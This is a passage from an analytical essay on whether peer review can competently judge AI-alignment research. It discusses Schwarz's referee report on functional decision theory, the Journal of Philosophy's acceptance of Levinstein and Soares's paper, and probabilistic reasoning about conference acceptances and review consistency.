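Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case, in which the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens damage of $1,000,000. An agent who would pay is always blackmailed and loses $1,000, while one who would refuse is blackmailed only by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 0.09%, she loses $900 on average by refusing, so she refuses even after receiving the letter, but if the chance is above 0.1%, she pays. By the same arithmetic, if the demand is $1, she refuses only if the chance of a mistake is below one in a million.

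In 2022, a commenter on the blog said Schwarz had made a major mistake by ignoring how the answer depends on the error rate. Schwarz replied that he needed only one possible case in which a functional agent refuses to pay the dollar, and that such a case exists. Another defender, on LessWrong, argued that someone holding the letter may be only a hypothetical person the blackmailer is considering, and that her decision determines whether she is real. Schwarz answered that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. He also admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises, and he didn't treat the example as grounds for rejection.

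He did object to the repeated claim that functional agents "outperform" the others, since that depends on how one measures performance. A person who already holds the letter does better by paying, though a selfish person known to refuse may do better over a lifetime. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem. A causal theorist can reply that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in the public version of the paper that they had no formal definition of fairness.

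In Schwarz's own counterexample, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born. He would rather exist miserably than not exist, so he should have children according to the theory. An agent following causal decision theory would stay childless and happy.

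Commenters replied that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own father did too, and so on indefinitely. One added that the comparison is unfair, because childlessness brings the causal agent a good life and the functional agent no life. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to believe his father faced the same choice, and asked to see the theory properly applied to the case. This is probably his weakest example, since the result depends so much on what one assumes about the family history. But his critics couldn't settle it by calculation either, because the theory has no general method for drawing the map G.

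His most technical complaint was about that gap. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction and stop. If an agent's procedure in fact outputs "take one box", then the claim that it outputs "take both" is a mathematical falsehood, and anything follows from it, including that the box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

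Yudkowsky and Soares call this difficulty technical rather than philosophical, and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison is of limited help because nobody knows whether the conjecture is false, whereas a functional agent may be quite sure what her procedure recommends and must still suppose that it recommends something else. Schwarz suggested that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes", which is false but possible, and he couldn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't done this.

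Several other complaints concerned the writing and scholarship:

- The paper slid between "what would happen if you took one box?" and "what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box?" If you can see that the box is empty, the ordinary answer to the first question is that you would get nothing. Schwarz listed the passages to change.
- Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief, carries over to their theory. Schwarz argued that it doesn't, and identified the conditions in Joyce's book that their theory breaks.
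- They did not discuss Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory or David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, although both defend similar views for similar reasons.
- They treated it as settled that both standard theories give wrong answers, when the defenders of each deny it.

The public version of the paper cites a 1994 article by Gauthier but neither of the works Schwarz named. He seems to have refereed a different draft, because he quotes a sentence that isn't in the public version. A MIRI researcher later guessed that Schwarz's complaints about the missing literature were completely legitimate.

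### Whether he understood the paper

One reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, declined to answer Schwarz on his blog, citing "his confusion about the theory". If that criticism were fair, the rejection would support the capacity claim.

The refusal doesn't look fair. Schwarz explained the theory accurately, noticed that the paper described it in two incompatible ways, and said which one to keep. He suggested fixes for most of the problems he raised. He called the central point significant and thought the paper could probably have been published after a few more rounds of major revision. One commenter on the EA Forum considered this the most newsworthy part of his report, because people with no formal training in philosophy and no academic co-author hardly ever get so close to publishing in a good philosophy journal.

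A better objection is that he answered a different question from the one MIRI cared about. Academic decision theorists mostly ask what makes a choice rational, while alignment researchers want to know what sort of decision-maker it would be wise to build. A philosopher can believe that taking both boxes is rational and still advise an engineer to build a machine that takes one. This resembles adamShimi's worry that competent reviewers would ignore the alignment question.

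But Schwarz did consider the engineer. He would change what the agent wants, not how it decides. In one example, the police hold a woman and her clone, who reasons exactly as she does. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the woman is selfish and follows causal decision theory, she confesses. If she cares about the clone's years as much as her own, she looks at the total. When the clone stays silent, her silence makes the total two years instead of ten, and when the clone confesses, the total is ten either way. So she has a reason to stay silent and no reason to confess. Schwarz and the commenter who raised the error rate both understand the proposal, but the commenter objected that it blurs the line between an agent's goals and its strategy, and gives up hope of a provably correct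 AI.

Schwarz defended causal decision theory, but he also took new objections to it seriously. In November 2022 a commenter described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that obeys the majority. Each autopilot can assume that the other two will agree and outvote it, so by causal reasoning its own commands make no difference. Schwarz granted that it was somewhat intuitive for each autopilot to act as if it controlled the others, and that causal decision theory doesn't recommend this. He wasn't sure that arbitrary AI systems should follow the theory.

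This refusal counts against the capacity claim, because an ordinary journal found a specialist who could say where a theory developed on forums was unclear and what would fix it. It is still a single report, and we don't know what any other referee wrote. There is also a selection effect, because a referee who had skimmed the paper would be unlikely to post his report online. The refusal gives the cost claim some support too, since at least two rounds of review did not lead to publication, though they did produce detailed criticism.

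### The paper that a journal accepted

Meanwhile, Soares was working on another paper about the same theory with Benjamin Levinstein, one of the philosophers who later reviewed Carlsmith's report. MIRI announced the paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), in March 2017, and they presented it that May at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. According to MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), it had been accepted by the *Journal of Philosophy*, which a poll had ranked second in the discipline for quality. It appeared in May 2020, more than three years after MIRI announced it.

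The title comes from an old story that Yudkowsky and Soares also use. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to meet him. In their version, Death predicts people perfectly, fleeing costs the equivalent of $1,000 and survival is worth $1,000,000. A functional agent accepts that Death will be wherever he goes, so he stays and saves the $1,000. A causal agent treats Death's location as independent of his choice, so whichever option he expects to take, the other looks better.

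Yudkowsky and Soares then offer him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him a 50% chance of survival. He turns it down because he reasons that he already has at least that chance. They call his refusal wildly irrational. Schwarz thinks most causal theorists would not accept such cases as counterexamples.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defended a theory that many of its likely referees rejected, but its abstract describes a narrower project than the refused paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. It offers new counterexamples to the standard theories and presents functional decision theory as a solution. In one counterexample, the best action is "causally dominated", meaning that, to a causal theorist, another action is at least as good however things outside the agent's control turn out, and sometimes better. Yudkowsky and Soares worked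 through nine dilemmas, diagnosed what was wrong with each rival theory, and applied their own to voting and going to the gym, which gave a referee more to object to.

The authorship also differed. Levinstein had posts at Rutgers and the University of Illinois, and knew the literature that Schwarz had found missing from the other paper. He was listed second on the workshop version and first in the journal.

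The 2017 abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* stated that both standard theories face "fatal counterexamples", and a manuscript labelled for the journal still had the phrase. The published abstract has only "counterexamples". This is also the kind of correction Schwarz wanted, since a causal theorist wouldn't call the cases fatal. A referee may have asked for it, or the authors may have reconsidered.

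The acceptance makes it hard to argue that philosophy journals were closed to the theory or to an author from MIRI. We can't infer from it how the same journal would have treated the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares, or whether Soares could have published without an academic partner. Nor did it mean that philosophers had been persuaded. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had also read a revised version of the paper by Soares and Levinstein, wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that academic decision theorists did not take the theory seriously and had rarely discussed it in public.

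### Work with no record of submission

Some influential texts in the same line of research seem never to have appeared in a refereed venue. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* as a blog post, and Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) as a report from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. We can't tell from these citations whether either author tried a journal, and authors rarely announce their rejections. Without Schwarz's blog post, *Functional Decision Theory* would also look like a paper that was put on arXiv and never submitted. The same uncertainty affects Ryan's guess that about two excellent papers a year couldn't find a place.

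To show that a text was never submitted, we would need its author to say so, preferably with a reason. Such statements are hard to find for particular texts. The alignment researchers who spoke to Krueger said that conference papers were too much work for too few new readers, but they were explaining a general habit. MIRI also stopped disclosing some of its research, and venues can hardly be blamed for not reviewing it.

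People close to MIRI gave different reasons for its distance from academic philosophy. One defender of functional decision theory thought MIRI wasn't very good at talking to philosophers and had too many competing priorities to put enough effort into a scholarly exchange. The researcher who accepted Schwarz's complaints about the literature was less apologetic. He thought philosophers were often ineffective at answering the philosophical questions he cared about. That could mean they lacked the ability to judge the work, but he went on to suggest that they simply had other priorities, in which case they might still have been able to referee it.

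Some authors may still have kept good work on the forums because they rightly expected incompetent reviews. But someone has to submit a paper to test that expectation. Authors who submitted and got uncomprehending reports could publish them, as Schwarz published his, and readers could then judge who had misunderstood whom.

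## How much an acceptance can show

Outsiders rarely get to read a report like Schwarz's. How much they can learn from an acceptance alone depends on how likely the venue would have been to accept the paper without being able to judge it.

### Competent, closed and guessing venues

A conference that accepts a conceptual alignment paper could be one of three kinds:

- a competent venue has reviewers who can judge the work;
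- a closed venue has no such reviewers and refuses the work by default;
- a guessing venue has no such reviewers either, but accepts the work about as often as it accepts anything else.

The capacity claim is true of both closed and guessing venues. People who cite an acceptance as evidence against this claim are usually thinking only of closed venues.

Suppose, for illustration, that a competent venue would accept the paper with probability 0.35, a closed one with probability 0.05 and a guessing one with probability 0.27. An acceptance is then 7 times as probable from a competent venue as from a closed one (0.35/0.05), but only about 1.3 times as probable as from a guessing one (0.35/0.27). Given these likelihood ratios, someone who began by thinking all three equally likely should now assign a probability of 52% to the venue being competent, 40% to it guessing and 7% to it being closed.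 The acceptance has made a closed venue much less likely, but it has also made a guessing venue more likely than before.

Some acceptances may involve guessing, because a large conference has to decide on every paper even when it lacks the right reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that reviewers "may not be topically qualified" for new subjects, and that even experienced ones may struggle while a community of experts is still forming. NeurIPS still accepted 24.5% of 21,575 submissions that year, about the usual share. To make collusion harder, it also relied less on reviewers' bids, so a reviewer who wanted to read an unusual paper was less likely to get it.

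It is also plausible that venues were closed to such arguments. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reprinted the instructions that NeurIPS gave its reviewers in 2014. Under "Quality", these asked: "Is this a complete piece of work, or merely a position paper?" A reviewer could have taken "merely" as a reason to mark down a conceptual argument without looking for a flaw in it. That reviewer would have been unwilling, rather than unable, to assess the argument, but outsiders who see only the decision can't tell the difference.

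The 0.27 in the example comes from ICLR 2026, whose official acceptance rate was 27.4%. ICLR divided 5,355 acceptances by all 19,525 valid submissions, including those that authors withdrew or organisers desk-rejected. It accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision. Either rate works if the competent venue's rate uses the same denominator. Comparing the competent venue's 35% chance per submission with a 38.9% chance per decision would wrongly suggest that an acceptance is evidence against competence.

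The usual rate also differs between years and authors. ICLR reports a rate of 32% for 2025, and Paper Copilot lists 31% for 2024, the year ICLR accepted the position paper by Ngo and his co-authors. About a fifth of the submissions in 2026 had no author on the programme committee, and ICLR accepted those that reached full review at about half the rate of the others. They may have been weaker papers. But many papers by independent researchers from the forums would belong to this group, and if a venue that guesses is harder on outsiders, its acceptance of an outsider's paper is less likely to be luck.

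For highly ranked philosophy journals, Schwarz put the acceptance rate below 5%, so an editor who guessed would accept the paper at most one time in twenty. If a competent editor would accept it one time in five, an acceptance is at least four times as likely from a competent editor as from one who guesses. The *Journal of Philosophy*'s acceptance of the paper by Levinstein and Soares is therefore probably better evidence than a typical conference acceptance. A special issue may accept a larger share of submissions, which would lower that ratio.

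### Rejections that nobody mentions

Authors can also try again after a rejection. If each attempt succeeds with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of at least one acceptance in n attempts is 1 − (1 − a)^n. With the same illustrative figures, four attempts change the picture considerably:

| | Competent venues | Closed venues | Guessing venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance on a single attempt | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
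| At least one acceptance in four attempts | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| Three rejections, then an acceptance | 0.096 | 0.043 | 0.105 |

The middle row applies when a reader knows only that the paper was accepted and that its author was prepared to submit it up to four times. The ratio against closed venues falls from 7 to about 4.4, and against guessing venues from 1.3 to about 1.15. If the reader also learns that three rejections came first, the ratio against closed venues falls to 2.2, and the history is slightly more likely from guessing venues than from competent ones. The same acceptance can therefore count for or against competence, depending on earlier rejections, which authors seldom mention.

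Such rejections are common. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the NeurIPS programme in 2014, later searched for the 1,264 papers the conference had rejected that year and found 427 in other venues, including 72 at AAAI, 33 at ICML and 15 at a later NeurIPS. Published papers don't normally list earlier rejections, so outsiders usually learn of one like Ngo's only if the author mentions it.

*A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models resubmission as a game. A conference sets a bar for acceptance, and authors choose between trying again and settling for an outlet certain to take the paper, such as arXiv. If authors know how good their papers are, each one either never submits or resubmits until the paper gets in, so the conference eventually accepts every submitted paper even though it rejects many in each round. To keep out work below a certain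 standard, it therefore has to set its bar above that standard. The difference grows with the conference's prestige, its reviewers' inaccuracy and its authors' patience.

Many forum writers have little patience with peer review. Someone who thinks it is a waste of time will probably give up after one or two rejections, and so has fewer chances to be accepted by luck. If the cost claim is true, the acceptances forum writers do get are therefore slightly better evidence against the capacity claim.

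Picking examples has the same effect as resubmitting. Suppose ten people each send one paper to a closed venue, and none resubmits. The venue still has a 40% chance of accepting at least one, compared with 96% for a guessing venue and 99% for a competent one. A defender of peer review can cite the accepted paper, but nobody can tell how much its acceptance shows without knowing about the other nine.

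### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 Cortes and Lawrence chose about 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, but assigned the area chairs by hand so that both had the necessary expertise. The committees worked independently, and authors had to answer both sets of reviews. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

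The conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The detailed 2021 counts in this table come from *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026), and the percentages are calculated from the counts.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
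| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate if both had chosen at random | 38.7% | 35.1% |

In both years, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2014 figure is rough because it came from few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence thought a second committee could also accept anywhere from 38% to 62% of accepted papers. Some accepted papers would probably have satisfied almost any committee, while others were borderline, so the overall rate doesn't mean that each had an even chance. The committees did clearly better than chance, mostly because they agreed about what to reject.

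These results are why the competent venue gets only a 35% chance of accepting the paper. Reliable reviewers might accept a good paper nine times out of ten, and an acceptance would then favour competence over guessing by more than three to one. Most of that advantage disappears when the decision depends so much on who the reviewers are. For the same reason, rejections are also weaker evidence. With the illustrative figures, a competent venue is about 0.9 times as likely to reject the paper as a guessing one (0.65/0.73). ICML's rejection of Ngo's paper is therefore almost no evidence about whether the reviewers could judge it.

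The 2021 figures also cast doubt on the calculation for four attempts, which treated each attempt as independent. The committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, but only 14.9% of those that the other committee hadn't accepted. When reviewers can judge a paper at all, one rejection makes another more likely. Suppose the competent venue's chance of accepting the paper falls by the same proportion, from 35% to about 23%, for every attempt after the first rejection. The chance of success within four attempts is then about 70%, slightly below the guessing venue's 72%. On these assumptions, an acceptance after an unknown number of attempts doesn't favour competence over guessing. However, authors usually revise a paper before they resubmit it, which should raise its chances at a competent venue.

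Neither experiment tested conceptual papers separately. Both used random samples of NeurIPS submissions, which were overwhelmingly ordinary machine-learning research. The committees could have been much less consistent about a paper like Turner's, which the conference accepted in 2021, or more consistent because it proved a theorem.

### Measurements since 2021

No conference seems to have run such an experiment since, although NeurIPS received more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2021. Huang, an independent researcher, tried to estimate the same quantity from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025. Huang separated differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulated two committees for each paper. The two committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, depending on the year, and Huang found no robust trend. In the simulation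 for ICLR 2024, a second committee with three or four reviewers would have rejected 35% to 38% of the accepted papers.

These figures are probably somewhat too low. Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, leaving out withdrawn papers. With four reviewers per committee, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers, while the real ones had disagreed on 26.6%. With three reviewers, the simulated rate was closer to the real one. The work is a preprint from October 2026 and hasn't been peer reviewed.

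A broader measurement suggests something similar. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences to measure how often independent reviewers agreed when comparing pairs of papers. They agreed 61% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

Less evidence of this kind exists for journals. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers resubmitted papers to the same journals that had recently published them. Only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine papers went through review again and eight were rejected, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". The experiment was small, took place decades ago, and didn't involve philosophy, but it is a reason not to assume that journal referees are more consistent just because they have more time.

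### What authors choose to submit

The calculations so far have taken the paper as given, but authors submit what they expect to pass. Suppose the forums hold 100 unpublished arguments. Twenty rest on a theorem or an experiment, and a conference would accept 35% of those. It would accept 5% of the other 80. If authors submit 18 of the 20 and only two of the 80, the conference will accept about six of the 20 submissions, or 32%. Anyone who compared this with the usual rate would think that the conference accepts forum arguments as readily as other papers. If authors had submitted all 100, it would have accepted about 11%.

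This hypothetical conference reviews arguments with proofs competently but doesn't accept arguments without them. The main papers accepted before 2022, such as Armstrong and Mindermann's on inferring preferences, had proofs, so a conference like this could have produced the same record. Ngo's position paper is more useful evidence here because it had no theorem for reviewers to check.

Authors are much worse at predicting how reviewers will rate a particular paper. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. Although respondents had been told that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions in recent years, the median author gave their own paper a 70% chance. The conference accepted 25.8% that year. Authors with several submissions also ranked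 them by scientific contribution, and their rankings disagreed with the decisions about a third of the time. So authors may choose a suitable kind of paper to submit, but we shouldn't assume that they reliably pick their best one.

In this survey, forecasts of up to 35% were close to the actual acceptance rates, while higher forecasts bore no relation to them. This gives mild support to forum writers who don't submit because they think rejection is likely. But Rastogi and colleagues surveyed only people who had submitted papers, and a writer who has never dealt with a conference may have a much poorer idea of what reviewers want.

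### What the reviews add

A guessing venue can easily make a decision, but it can't easily produce a report that finds the weak premise in an argument. Suppose a competent reviewer writes such a report half the time, and a reviewer who doesn't understand the work does so one time in twenty. Whatever the decision was, one such report is then ten times as likely to come from a competent venue as from a closed or guessing one.

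Reviews can also be evidence that a venue wasn't competent to judge a paper. A reviewer who understood none of the argument could still ask for benchmarks, or praise the writing and paraphrase the abstract. On the 2014 NeurIPS form, a confidence score of 1 meant the review was an "educated guess", because the paper was outside the reviewer's area or extremely hard to understand. Two enthusiastic reviews with that score would be poor evidence that the conference could judge the paper. In a set of ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, Huang found that more confident reviewers gave slightly lower scores, so unqualified reviewers may not be especially harsh.

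Scores are a poor substitute for the text of the reviews. NeurIPS noticed in 2025 that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion with the area chair. Area chairs sometimes got papers accepted against the reviewers' wishes, and got some highly rated papers rejected after finding problems the reviewers had missed. In these cases, the best evidence of competent reviewing may be in a discussion outsiders can't read.

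The available reviews are also a selected sample. ICLR's public records include rejected and withdrawn papers, but the public data from NeurIPS cover only accepted ones, according to Huang. A search of NeurIPS reviews will therefore miss most rejected papers, whether reviewers misunderstood them or had good reasons to reject them.

Recent reviews may not even show what a person thought. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that ICML desk-rejected 497 papers because 398 people who were required to review because they had submitted papers broke its rules on language models. That year, ICLR ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and warned area chairs about any that both classified as entirely machine-written. A perceptive objection written by a language model shows that the argument was open to criticism, but not that the venue had anyone who could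 have raised it. Reviews from before ChatGPT hardly have this problem, and they date from the years when forum writers first made the capacity claim.

The cost claim depends more on whether the reviews helped the author. Rastogi and colleagues cite a survey of authors at 56 computer science conferences, in which 34% called their reviews very helpful, 53% somewhat helpful and 13% no help at all. All of these authors had their papers accepted, which probably improved their opinion of the reviewers.

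### Accepted papers can be wrong

Even competent reviewers miss mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used an error checker built on GPT-5 to examine 2,500 published papers. The checker flagged potentially substantive mistakes, such as an invalid proof or a wrong formula in a main result, in 23.8% of the ICLR papers and 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers. The researchers reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes, both minor and substantive, and confirmed 263, most of them minor. The checker also missed 40% of the mistakes they had planted in other papers, so the real number of errors is probably higher.

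Acceptance doesn't guarantee that an argument is correct, even when it is a proof and reviewers know exactly what to check. For example, a 2021 ICLR paper included a theorem that a certain neural network always represents different graphs differently. The proof assumed that if two graphs have the same pooled features, they must also have the same end nodes, which doesn't follow. *FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended acceptance. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where two committees reviewed the same submissions, one committee sometimes caught a faulty proof that the other had missed.

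Bianchi and colleagues deliberately left out questions of judgement, which make up most disputes about a conceptual argument. No checker can determine whether future AI systems will have broad goals. A second committee can't settle it either. As Cortes and Lawrence pointed out, two committees can agree and both be wrong, for example if both choose papers by the number of references.

They also compared the reviewers' 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. The reviewers were apparently better at recognising weak papers than at predicting which good ones would matter. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

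A paper can be important to machine learning without being important to AI risk. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that a theorem about power-seeking is correct, and thinks that if it is, there is a 30% chance that real AI systems will meet its conditions. The chance that the theorem is correct and applies to real systems is then 24%. If a conference accepts the paper and the reader becomes 95% sure that the theorem is correct, this rises to 28.5%. Complete certainty that the theorem is correct would raise it only to 30%.

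Most of the doubt is therefore about the conditions, and reviewers can approve a theorem like Turner's or Thornley's without judging whether they hold. Ngo's reviewers did read the doubtful premises, but even they could recommend the paper without accepting its conclusion.
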